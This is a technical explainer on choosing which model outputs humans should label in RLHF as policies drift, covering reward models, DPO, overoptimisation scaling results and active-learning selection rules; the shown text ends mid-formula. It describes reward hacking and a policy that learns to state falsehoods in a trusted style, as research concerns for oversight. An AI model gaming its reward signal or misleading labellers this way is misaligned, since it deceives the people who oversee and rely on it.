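# Choosing which model outputs humans should label as policies drift

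## How human preference labels train a model, and why the labels go out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, and traces the modern method to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer the objective from comparisons instead.

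Language models became the best-known use of training on human preferences. A helpful answer is hard to define and slow to write, but most people who read two answers can say which they prefer. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Labels cost money, and a model in training produces far more text than anyone could read, so developers have to choose what people will label. This choice is difficult because the model keeps changing, and labels that fitted its output at the start of training may fit it badly by the end.

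### One round of training

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model built on GPT-3, is an old but clear example of the process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to prompts. Training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers produced the starting policy ("policy" is researchers' term for the model being trained to respond to prompts). The team then sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of people. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

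To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward of zero therefore has no special meaning, and no particular reward separates acceptable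 answers from unacceptable ones.

Developers do not usually let the policy pursue the score without limit. Training maximises the average, over the policy's responses y to prompts x, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. The log term averages out to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave a reason for this penalty that bears directly on labelling: it keeps the policy's outputs close to the reward model's own training data.

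Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known mathematical form, so developers can rewrite each reward as a log-ratio of policy probabilities.

A developer can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the newest policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. Some AI companies have collected new labels as often as weekly. OpenAI mostly did not do this for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons were of outputs from the supervised models, which had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

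### Why the reward model's errors grow

As training goes on, the policy produces different kinds of response. This is policy drift, and it means the reward model has to score responses unlike the ones people labelled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose the longer answer was always better among the labelled answers. The reward model then scores longer answers higher, so the policy writes longer and longer answers, and the score keeps rising even after extra length stops helping.

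Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, measured this decay on small tasks where they could compute the right score, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short answer. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and checked how often it agreed with the true score on pairs from the current policy. On most tasks agreement fell as the policy trained, at some points to around 50%, which is chance level. When they kept adding fresh labels, agreement stayed well above chance.

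Collecting more labels on the old policy's responses may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model with limited capacity cannot match human judgment everywhere, so training minimizes its error on the responses that the starting policy tends to produce. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model would fit best, and even unlimited labels on the old responses would not lead training to it. A reward model that could match human judgment perfectly would avoid this problem, but only with unlimited data, which is not available in practice.

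To deal with outdated labels, Ackermann and colleagues reuse them but give more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be likely to generate. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reweighting. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving only the reference point of the KL penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Reweighting also cannot provide judgments about responses that the old policy almost never generated.

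Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The policy therefore also drifts toward overrated responses. If a score equals true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that a response scoring 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Error accounts for the other point. With only this kind of error, true quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues expect that when quality falls, the main cause is the reward model failing outside its training data.

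### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or drops. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

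Measuring the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a simulated labeller, a strong model that supplies preference labels in place of people. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the true quality of responses. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest, and tracked the gold score throughout.

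The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two short formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still fit.

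Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the fall, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The design has limits because the simulated labeller never contradicted itself and belonged to the same model family as the reward models trained to imitate it. The design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Still, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in performance for DPO and two related methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. With a weak penalty, performance peaked after a quarter of the training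 data and then declined.

Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model each time, should add βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a simulated labeller. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. These results match the formula only loosely, because the most robust set-up restarted the policy from its original state each round. Training on all the labels so far also beat training on the newest batch alone, so old labels keep some of their value.

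Collecting more labels, by itself, improves results slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true reward they could reach with each reward model. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted about as well, while growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Their theory assumes that pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. The slow growth is therefore a result about pairs chosen that way, and a developer who chooses them well might do better.

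### What more labels can settle

Which outputs are worth labelling depends on why the reward model is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more labels remove. For example, if people have labelled only answers under 300 words and the policy begins to write 900-word answers, the existing labels cannot show whether the extra length helps, but a modest number of labels on long answers would.

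Label noise is the variation in human judgments that remains however many labels a developer collects. When Stiennon and colleagues labeled the same sample of summary pairs, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. A hundred more labels on one contested pair would show how opinion splits, but the next label would still be unpredictable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which includes this noise, about 27% of labels favor the worse response when the true rewards differ by 1. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues simulated labels with the formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels.

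When a reward model predicts a 50% chance that labellers will prefer one response to another, it may have no relevant data, or labellers may be evenly split. Some disagreement reflects differences in labellers' expertise and values rather than noise, and Liu and colleagues list whose preferences a reward model should represent as an open problem in the field.

### The decision

A developer has a labelling budget, meaning a fixed number of preference labels to collect. The policy keeps changing and producing new responses, so the developer must choose which ones to show people.

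Developers choose which prompts to collect labels for, such as coding or medical questions, and common or unusual requests. They also choose which pairs of responses to compare for each prompt, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses per prompt, which makes 179,700 possible pairs, and labelled 300 of them. A reward model learns very little from a comparison of two near-identical answers, but it may learn a lot from a comparison of a familiar answer with a new kind of answer. Developers can also choose who does the labelling, and Liu and colleagues study this choice together with the choice of comparisons.

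Labels collected before training starts cannot cover responses that do not exist yet. If collection waits until the end, a faulty reward model will already have guided most of the training. Singhal and colleagues divide a total label budget over several collection times. In their experiments, they collected labels on a fixed schedule and chose only which pairs to label.

The value of a label also depends on its purpose. A developer who wants a better reward model should value a label by how much it improves the model's scoring of responses the policy is likely to produce. Someone responsible for oversight, who must notice and correct what the policy does wrong, wants labels that expose serious failures. These aims can favor different labels. If the policy sometimes gives dangerous advice and the reward model already scores that advice low, labeling it barely changes the reward model, but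 the overseer still needs to know that the policy is giving it.

Preference labels also suit the overseer poorly because they record only which response is better. When both responses are dangerous, the labeler picks the less dangerous one, and the label doesn't show that either was dangerous. Rare failures are even harder to catch. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses has only about a 39% chance of appearing in a random sample of 5,000, and if it does appear, the labeler may still prefer the response that contains it.

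## Three ways to choose what to label: disagreement, uncertainty and coverage

A selection rule determines which pairs of responses people will label. With most rules, the developer gathers a pool of unlabelled pairs, a program scores each pair, and the pairs with the highest scores go to the labellers. The developer then retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the process with a new pool. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning. They compare each rule with a random baseline, which draws the same number of pairs from the same pool by chance.

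The rules differ in how they score a pair. Uncertainty sampling uses how unpredictable the pair's outcome is under the current reward model. Disagreement rules use how far the predictions of several reward models differ. Coverage rules don't use predictions, and score a pair by how little it resembles the pairs people have already labelled.

### Where the candidates come from

A score can only pick pairs that are in the pool, so choosing what goes into the pool is also a selection decision. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips of the current policy's behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) takes its candidates from a fixed dataset instead, so the agent does not have to act while people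 are labelling.

In most active learning, the pool of candidates to label is given. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that in RLHF the agent both changes the pool as it learns and picks from it. They argue that a rule that tries to learn the reward accurately for all behaviour will waste labels on behaviour the current policy would never show. The simplest remedy is to sample candidates from the current policy or to favour recent behaviour over old.

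Sampling from the current policy already does much of the selection before any response is scored, so random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds. A random sample contains each kind of response in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so the sample contains more of them as training goes on. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises the question of when active selection improves on random selection at all, if the pool is already rich and close to what the policy produces.

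The number of responses sampled per prompt also matters. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, that answer has a 2% chance of appearing among two responses to a prompt and an 18% chance among twenty. A developer who samples two responses per prompt will therefore rarely see it, whichever score they then use to choose what to label.

### Uncertainty sampling

Let p be the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that labellers will prefer the first response. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

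H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs with the highest entropy. With natural logarithms, entropy peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.199 when p is 0.95. Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, give two alternatives. Margin sampling picks the pairs with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely outcomes, and least-confidence sampling picks those whose most likely outcome has the lowest probability. A preference label has only two outcomes, so all three measures rank pairs in the same order, from p nearest 0.5 to p farthest from it. The rankings can differ when there are more than two outcomes.

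It is useful to label pairs where the predicted probability of preferring either response is near 0.5, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a single label carries the most information about the reward difference when that difference is small. If one response is far better, nearly every labeller chooses it, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether the difference is 3 or 5.

A single prediction of 0.5 cannot show whether the reward model lacks data, labellers are split or the two responses are almost the same. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that choosing pairs by the average entropy of the predictions selects the comparisons whose answers should be most random and which people find hardest to answer.

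Some researchers use this same quantity to discard pairs. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) drops any pair whose average entropy across an ensemble exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to predictions between 0.29 and 0.71, treating such pairs as inherently ambiguous. The filter helped slightly. Without it, results were close for most of training and slightly worse in the second half.

Ambiguous pairs can still be worth labelling. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot, using a simulated labeller that could call two clips equally good. Entropy and disagreement produced more of these ties than the other rules did, yet the robot learned better. This result may not carry over to labellers who have to pick a winner, because a recorded tie shows that two rewards are close, while a forced choice between equal clips is random.

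### Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents a selection rule designed for DPO. Half of the rule selects for certainty, although people often group it with uncertainty sampling.

The first stage chooses prompts, using the entropy of the policy's own writing. The policy writes N responses to a prompt x, and the score is

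−(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ | x)

A high score means that the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. In the second stage, the policy writes two responses to each surviving prompt, and a program computes the gap between the rewards that DPO implies for them:

|r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|, where r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The labeller receives the pairs with the largest gap. The model ranks these pairs most confidently, so uncertainty sampling would select them last.

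Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find confident mistakes. DPO weights each labelled pair by the logistic function of r̂(loser) − r̂(winner), so a pair counts for more if the model ranked it more wrongly. With a gap of 3, a wrongly ranked pair gets a weight of 0.95 and a correctly ranked pair gets 0.05. A pair with a large gap therefore adds much to training only if the model ranked it wrongly. Among the pairs they collected, random selection had given a fairly even spread of predictions, while the certainty stage had selected many confident errors.

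They tested the rule on two models of roughly 800 million parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate the labeller and running each setting nine times. The table gives win rates against the starting model's text (for film reviews) and against human-written summaries (for Reddit posts).

| Selection | Film reviews, 256 labels | Film reviews, 768 labels | Reddit summaries, 512 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 88% | 56% |
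| Entropy stage only | 74% | 89% | 58% |
| Certainty stage only | 82% | 90% | 60% |
| Both stages | 81% | 92% | 59% |

Most of the improvement came from the certainty stage, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using it alone. The entropy stage also takes a lot of computation. On the Reddit task, it required sampling eight summaries for each of 8,192 prompts, or 65,536 summaries, to choose 128 pairs. Neither stage helped with the first batch of 128 labels, because the policy was still identical to its starting version. Every implied reward was therefore zero, so there were no reward gaps by which to rank the pairs.

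The rule may also stop working later. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, tested it on newer models, and it did well with Gemma-2B but worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B. They suggest that once the implied rewards become accurate, the model already ranks most pairs with a large gap correctly, so it learns little from labels on them. This explanation fits the DPO weights above.

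Later papers describe Muldrew's rule differently, so comparisons that use Muldrew's name need careful reading. *CoAct* (2026) lists the rule as a baseline and describes its certainty stage as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty. That is ordinary uncertainty sampling, so a result for that version is weak evidence about the original.

### Disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, starting from different random weights or learning from different random samples of the labels. Their predictions should be similar when the labels provide enough information to determine the answer, but can differ otherwise. Researchers have used disagreement between models to choose training examples since 1992, a method called query by committee. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement the most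 common uncertainty-based rule.

The simplest measure is the variance of the predicted preference. If K members predict probabilities p₁ to p_K that the first response wins, and p̄ is their average, the score is

(1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues used this score in 2017. They trained each member on a sample of the labels drawn with replacement, sampled a large number of pairs of clips, and sent people the pairs with the highest variance. They called this method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

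Vote entropy uses only each member's favourite. Singhal, Huang and Fayek sample 20 responses to a prompt, and each of 20 ensemble members votes for the response to which it gives the highest reward. If V_j members vote for response j, the score is

−Σ (V_j / K) log (V_j / K)

A prompt scores zero when its votes are unanimous. In the experiment, the median prompt scored 0.41, about the score for a 17-to-3 split, and at least a tenth of prompts scored zero. This version scores a whole prompt, so the developer needs a second rule to choose which pair of outputs to label.

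A vote doesn't record how strongly a member prefers a response. Two members that predict 0.49 and 0.51 vote for different responses even though they almost agree, and two that predict 0.55 and 0.99 vote for the same one.

Mutual information deals with this by subtracting the unpredictability that the members have in common:

H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members' predictions. If every member predicts 0.5, both terms are 0.693 and the score is zero, because the members agree that both outcomes are equally likely. If half the members predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each member's entropy is only 0.056, so the score is 0.637. Uncertainty sampling would rank these two pairs equally. Singhal, Huang and Fayek treat the second term as an estimate of label noise and the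 score as epistemic uncertainty.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced this form of the score, now often called BALD, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the derivation, which starts with how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Because the label is not yet known, the calculation averages over the possible labels, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result equals how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. The calculation can therefore use an entropy over two possible labels, which takes one line, instead of an entropy over all the parameters, which is very hard to compute. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses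 the same form for pairwise preferences because it is simpler to compute than the equivalent forms.

In principle, the average should run over every set of parameters that fits the labels. *Subspace Inference* notes that this takes a lot of compute for large neural networks. An ensemble approximates the average with a handful of these parameter sets, called members. The approximation is useful only if the members differ where the labels don't determine the answer, and members that grow too similar will agree even there. To prevent this, Singhal, Huang and Fayek penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting weights. They also collect labels on 1,024 prompts before using disagreement, because members with almost no training disagree for reasons that have little to do with the data.

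### Coverage

Coverage rules directly measure how far policy drift has moved new responses from the labelled ones. They represent each candidate response as a point in space, usually using the list of numbers that a neural network computes internally when it processes the text. Candidates that the network represents similarly are close together. A candidate far from every labelled point is in a region where nobody has judged any responses.

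The standard version is the k-centre problem, which *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) applied to image classifiers. With a budget of b labels, the aim is to choose b points so that the worst-covered candidate lies as close as possible to some labelled or chosen point:

minimise over the choice of b points: maxᵢ minⱼ Δ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here i runs over all candidates, j runs over the labelled and chosen points, and Δ is distance. Finding the best choice is hard, but a simple procedure achieves a worst-case distance at most twice the best possible. It picks the candidate farthest from its nearest labelled point, treats that candidate as labelled, and repeats until the budget runs out.

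The main weakness of coverage is that it picks outliers early, such as garbled responses, because they lie far from everything else. The 2017 paper handles this by letting the algorithm leave a limited number of points uncovered. Coverage also doesn't take the reward model's predictions into account, so it can use labels on an unfamiliar region where the reward model already does well. And it gives as much weight to a type of response that the policy produces once in 10,000 responses as to one it produces constantly. This can be an advantage for oversight, since a rare new behaviour may be what an overseer needs to see, though a developer who wants a better average score may see it as waste.

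The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. Lee and colleagues joined the robot's states from both clips into one long list and used straight-line distance, and they note that swapping the order of the clips changes the distance. Measuring distance in a language model's internal representation has a different problem. Two responses may be close together because they share a topic and tone, even if one is true and the other false.

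Selecting for coverage also reduces redundant labelling, which the other scores don't prevent. If a pool contains 50 near-copies of one pair that splits the ensemble, a disagreement rule with a budget of 50 sends all of them to the labellers, though a few would be enough. Lee and colleagues therefore tested combinations that first narrow the pool by disagreement or entropy, then use the k-centre procedure to spread out the final picks. BAL-PM, a 2024 method, adds a term for prompt diversity to an uncertainty score.

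### A single score for coverage and uncertainty

ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the internal representation with a gradient. The gradient of a reward lists how much that reward would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly. Write g for the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. The score is

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already chosen

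Pairs whose gradients point in directions that earlier choices have already explored score low, and pairs that point somewhere new score high.

A linear model shows why the score measures both coverage and uncertainty. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(x, y), and only the weights w are unknown. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The reward difference is then w · z, and its gradient with respect to w is z. So g equals z, and the score measures coverage because it depends on how far the pair's feature difference goes beyond those already in the data.

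Suppose a statistician estimates w from noisy measurements of reward differences. The remaining variance in the estimate of w · z is the noise variance times zᵀ V⁻¹ z, where V includes a small constant on its diagonal to keep it invertible. This is the square of the same score, up to a constant factor, so in a linear model a pair is uncertain because the data do not cover its direction. Preference labels are choices rather than measurements, which changes how much each past pair counts in V, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

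Suppose there are two features, length and the use of tables, and humans have labelled 99 pairs in which the responses differed by one unit of length and nothing else. With a constant of 1 on the diagonal, V is 100 in the length direction and 1 in the table direction. Another pair that differs by one unit of length scores √(1/100), or 0.1. A pair that differs by one unit in its use of tables scores 1, and once it is labelled, the next such pair scores 0.71. Two near-identical answers score about zero because z is close to zero, so this measure avoids uncertainty sampling's mistake of selecting such pairs.

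In the linear case, the score depends on which pairs people compared but not on which response they chose, so reversing every label would leave all the scores unchanged. In a neural network, the labels affect the score because they change the parameters at which the program computes the gradient, but the score still doesn't measure whether the model's ranking is right.

Language models are not linear. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar score limits the error in the estimated reward difference for nonlinear networks, but their proof covers only very wide, fully connected ones. They say one step of the argument has no general proof yet for transformers, the architecture language models use.

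V has as many rows and columns as the gradient has entries, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it is far too large to store. The method therefore takes gradients only for a small set of added parameters, 1–2% of the model's size, and compresses each gradient at random to 8,192 numbers, which reduces V to about 67 million entries. It also scales the gradients to the same length, because long responses produce smaller gradients and the score would otherwise favour short ones.

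In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO used the score to choose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. It updated V after every pick so that the 50 differed from each other as well as from earlier choices. Across three models and two tasks, ActiveDPO generally reached higher average reward than random selection, Muldrew's rule and an earlier method that assumes a linear reward. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. In one setting all the methods performed about equally, and Lin and colleagues expect differences between selection methods to shrink as models grow.

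They also argue that the right choice of what to label depends on the model being trained. They made two models by fine-tuning Gemma-2B on different sets of examples, then trained each model on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the best win rate for one model produced the worst for the other. A score computed from the policy's own gradients can adapt to such differences between models, unlike a fixed external measure of similarity.

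### What the scores cost to compute

Random selection requires no computation beyond generating the responses that humans will label. Uncertainty sampling also runs the reward model once on each candidate response. With DPO, the reward comes from the policy, so this pass runs through the language model.

Training and scoring with an ensemble of K separate reward models takes K times the compute of a single model. Most recent systems avoid this by sharing the part that needs the most compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps one pretrained language model frozen and trains only an ensemble of small networks on top of it, an arrangement called an epistemic neural network. Singhal, Huang and Fayek likewise run their 20 members on one shared encoding of each response. But if the shared model represents a true answer and a false one in nearly the same way, no member can distinguish them, and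 all of them are likely to make the same mistake.

Selecting for coverage requires one internal representation per candidate and then many distance calculations. Picking 500 of 10,000 candidates takes about 5 million distance calculations for the picks alone. Lee and colleagues found that coverage slowed selection noticeably and, on their robot task, gave no improvement over random choice. ActiveDPO takes more compute per candidate than the other scores because it requires a backward pass through the language model as well as a forward one.

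The largest expense is often generating candidate responses that nobody will label. In Singhal, Huang and Fayek's main experiment, with a one-billion-parameter policy, their method generated 3.84 million responses over three runs, compared with 384,000 for ordinary online training. It used about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67, but only 81,800 labels instead of 192,000, partly because the ensemble labelled many of the remaining prompts itself. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra computing costs about $280, or a quarter of a cent for each label saved. Human labels cost far more than that. With a policy hundreds of times larger, computing would cost more but labels would not, so the two costs would be closer.

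### Four pairs and what each rule picks

The table below applies the scores to four candidate pairs, with an ensemble of five members. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Predicted probability that the first response wins | Entropy of the average | Variance | Mutual information | Distance from labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two near-identical answers | 0.5 from all five | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
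| B: a new kind of answer | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.686 | 0.082 | 0.187 | 0.4 |
| C: an unfamiliar format that all members overrate | 0.95 from all five | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D: a confident falsehood in a familiar style | 0.95 from all five | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A, just ahead of B, although a label on A would be nearly useless. B scores almost as high because its five predictions average 0.56, and the entropy of that average does not reflect how far apart they are.

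B has the most disagreement, whether measured by variance or by mutual information. The members' predictions on B have an average entropy of 0.499, and subtracting this from 0.686 leaves mutual information of 0.187, about 27% of the most that one preference label can provide. Vote entropy is less reliable here. Three members favour the first response in B and two favour the second, which gives 0.673. A would get the same score if tiny random differences split its votes three to two.

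Coverage selects C, which could be the most valuable of the four labels for repairing the reward model. All five ensemble members predict that the first response will win, but people would mostly choose the second. Mutual information gives C a score of zero because it calculates a label's expected benefit from the ensemble's own predictions. When all the members are wrong in the same way, the calculated probability that the label will confirm them is close to one.

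D has the same shared error but lies close to labelled data, so none of the three signals flags it. The members agree, the prediction is confident, and the style is familiar. ActiveDPO's score would probably be low too, if D's gradients resemble those of pairs that people have already compared. Yet D may be the most important pair for someone responsible for oversight, because it comes from a policy that has learned to state falsehoods in a style people trust.

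Muldrew's certainty stage is an exception among the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.95 means a reward gap of 2.94, so C and D would tie for first place. But in a real pool they would also tie with every other pair the model ranks as confidently, including those it ranks correctly, and the score would not separate D from them.

Shared errors are common enough to matter. Singhal, Huang and Fayek took 6,381 prompts on which their ensemble largely agreed and selected the pair it ranked most confidently for each. The ensemble's choice matched their simulated labeller's on 76.4% of these pairs and was wrong on the rest. Label noise cannot explain these errors, because the simulated labeller always gives the same answer to the same pair.

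A random draw gives D the same chance of being selected as any other pair. If pairs like D make up 1% of the pool, a random sample of 500 will include about five of them, while 500 pairs chosen by any of the three signals may include none. Labellers would still have to notice that the answer is false.

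## What mathematical proofs guarantee, and what they rule out

Researchers have proved how many labels a good selection rule can save, and when sampling from the policy is not enough. Most of these proofs use the linear model from the example of length and tables, with d known features. The reward difference between two responses is w · z, where w is the vector of unknown weights and z is the difference between the responses' features.

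### Random prompts and the one that is different

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) measures a policy by its suboptimality gap, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible response on the prompt where that loss is largest. The paper proves that picking prompts uniformly at random can leave a large gap.

Their example has N prompts, two responses to each, and two features. On all but one of the prompts, the better response has one more unit of the first feature and the same amount of the second. On the remaining prompt, the better response has half a unit less of the first feature and 0.87 units more of the second. Under the true weights, the better response scores higher by the same margin on every prompt.

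Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and the developer labels 500 at random. There is at least a 90% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt and every label favours the better response. Those labels carry no information about the second feature, so the fitted reward model puts all its weight on the first and ranks the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order. The policy loses 9.2 points of reward on that prompt.

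The loss averages only about 0.0009 points over all 10,000 prompts, so the gap matters far more for oversight than for the average score. The theorem shows only that such a collection of prompts can exist, and random choice may do well on other collections.

Das and colleagues' own rule, Active Preference Optimization (APO), scores every available pair by √(zᵀH⁻¹z) and selects the pair with the highest score for labeling. H is similar to the matrix V in ActiveDPO, but it weights each past pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, so predictable comparisons count for less. In the example, once one ordinary prompt has a label, the odd prompt scores higher than all the others, so APO selects it second at the latest.

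For the general case, they prove that after T labels the gap is at most about

d √(κ/T)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Four times as many labels halve the guaranteed gap. κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), so it depends on the most one-sided comparison. It is about 22 if rewards can differ by 3, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. In the example with 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million, and the bound is useless for any realistic budget even though APO finds the odd prompt almost immediately.

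### Labelling only above a threshold

APO uses its whole labeling budget, but Ji, He and Gu (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* that when prompts arrive one at a time, a developer can eventually stop paying for labels.

For each prompt, their algorithm picks one response at random and a second that could plausibly beat it by the widest margin. It then computes the same kind of uncertainty score for the pair. If the score is below a threshold Γ, nobody labels the pair and the policy stays the same. Otherwise, the algorithm draws a response from the policy, requests a label comparing it with the random one, and updates the policy.

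Ji and colleagues set the threshold Γ to about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest non-zero difference in reward between a best response and any other response to the same prompt. The error in an estimated reward difference is at most about √d times the uncertainty score, so when the score is below Γ, the error is less than Δ and can't make a worse response look best.

Each label also reduces the uncertainty in the direction it measures. A standard argument shows that the score can exceed Γ only about d/Γ² times, which gives a total of about

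d²/Δ² labels

however many prompts arrive. The total reward lost over all rounds, called the regret, is at most about d²/Δ. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm would buy a label in every round, and its regret bound would keep growing with the number of rounds.

The theorem compares the rule with labelling everything, so it does not show that the rule beats a random sample of the same size. The label counts it gives are also discouragingly high for language models. With 10 features and Δ = 0.5, the formula gives 400 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 2,048 features, roughly the number in the last layer of a small language model, it gives about 17 million. Δ will also be far below 0.5 in practice, because almost any good answer has a slightly worse variant, such as the same answer with one clumsy phrase.

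### When near-ties are worth labelling

APO and the threshold from Ji and colleagues both use the width of the uncertainty range for a reward difference. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that where the range lies also matters if the aim is to predict which response wins in every pair.

Suppose the labels so far put one pair's reward difference between 2 and 6, and another's between −0.3 and 0.5. The range for the first pair is ten times longer than 0.4, the half-width of the other, but its winner is already clear. The other pair could still go either way, so it is the one to label. Zhao and Jun's simple greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

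half-width of the range − |estimated reward difference|
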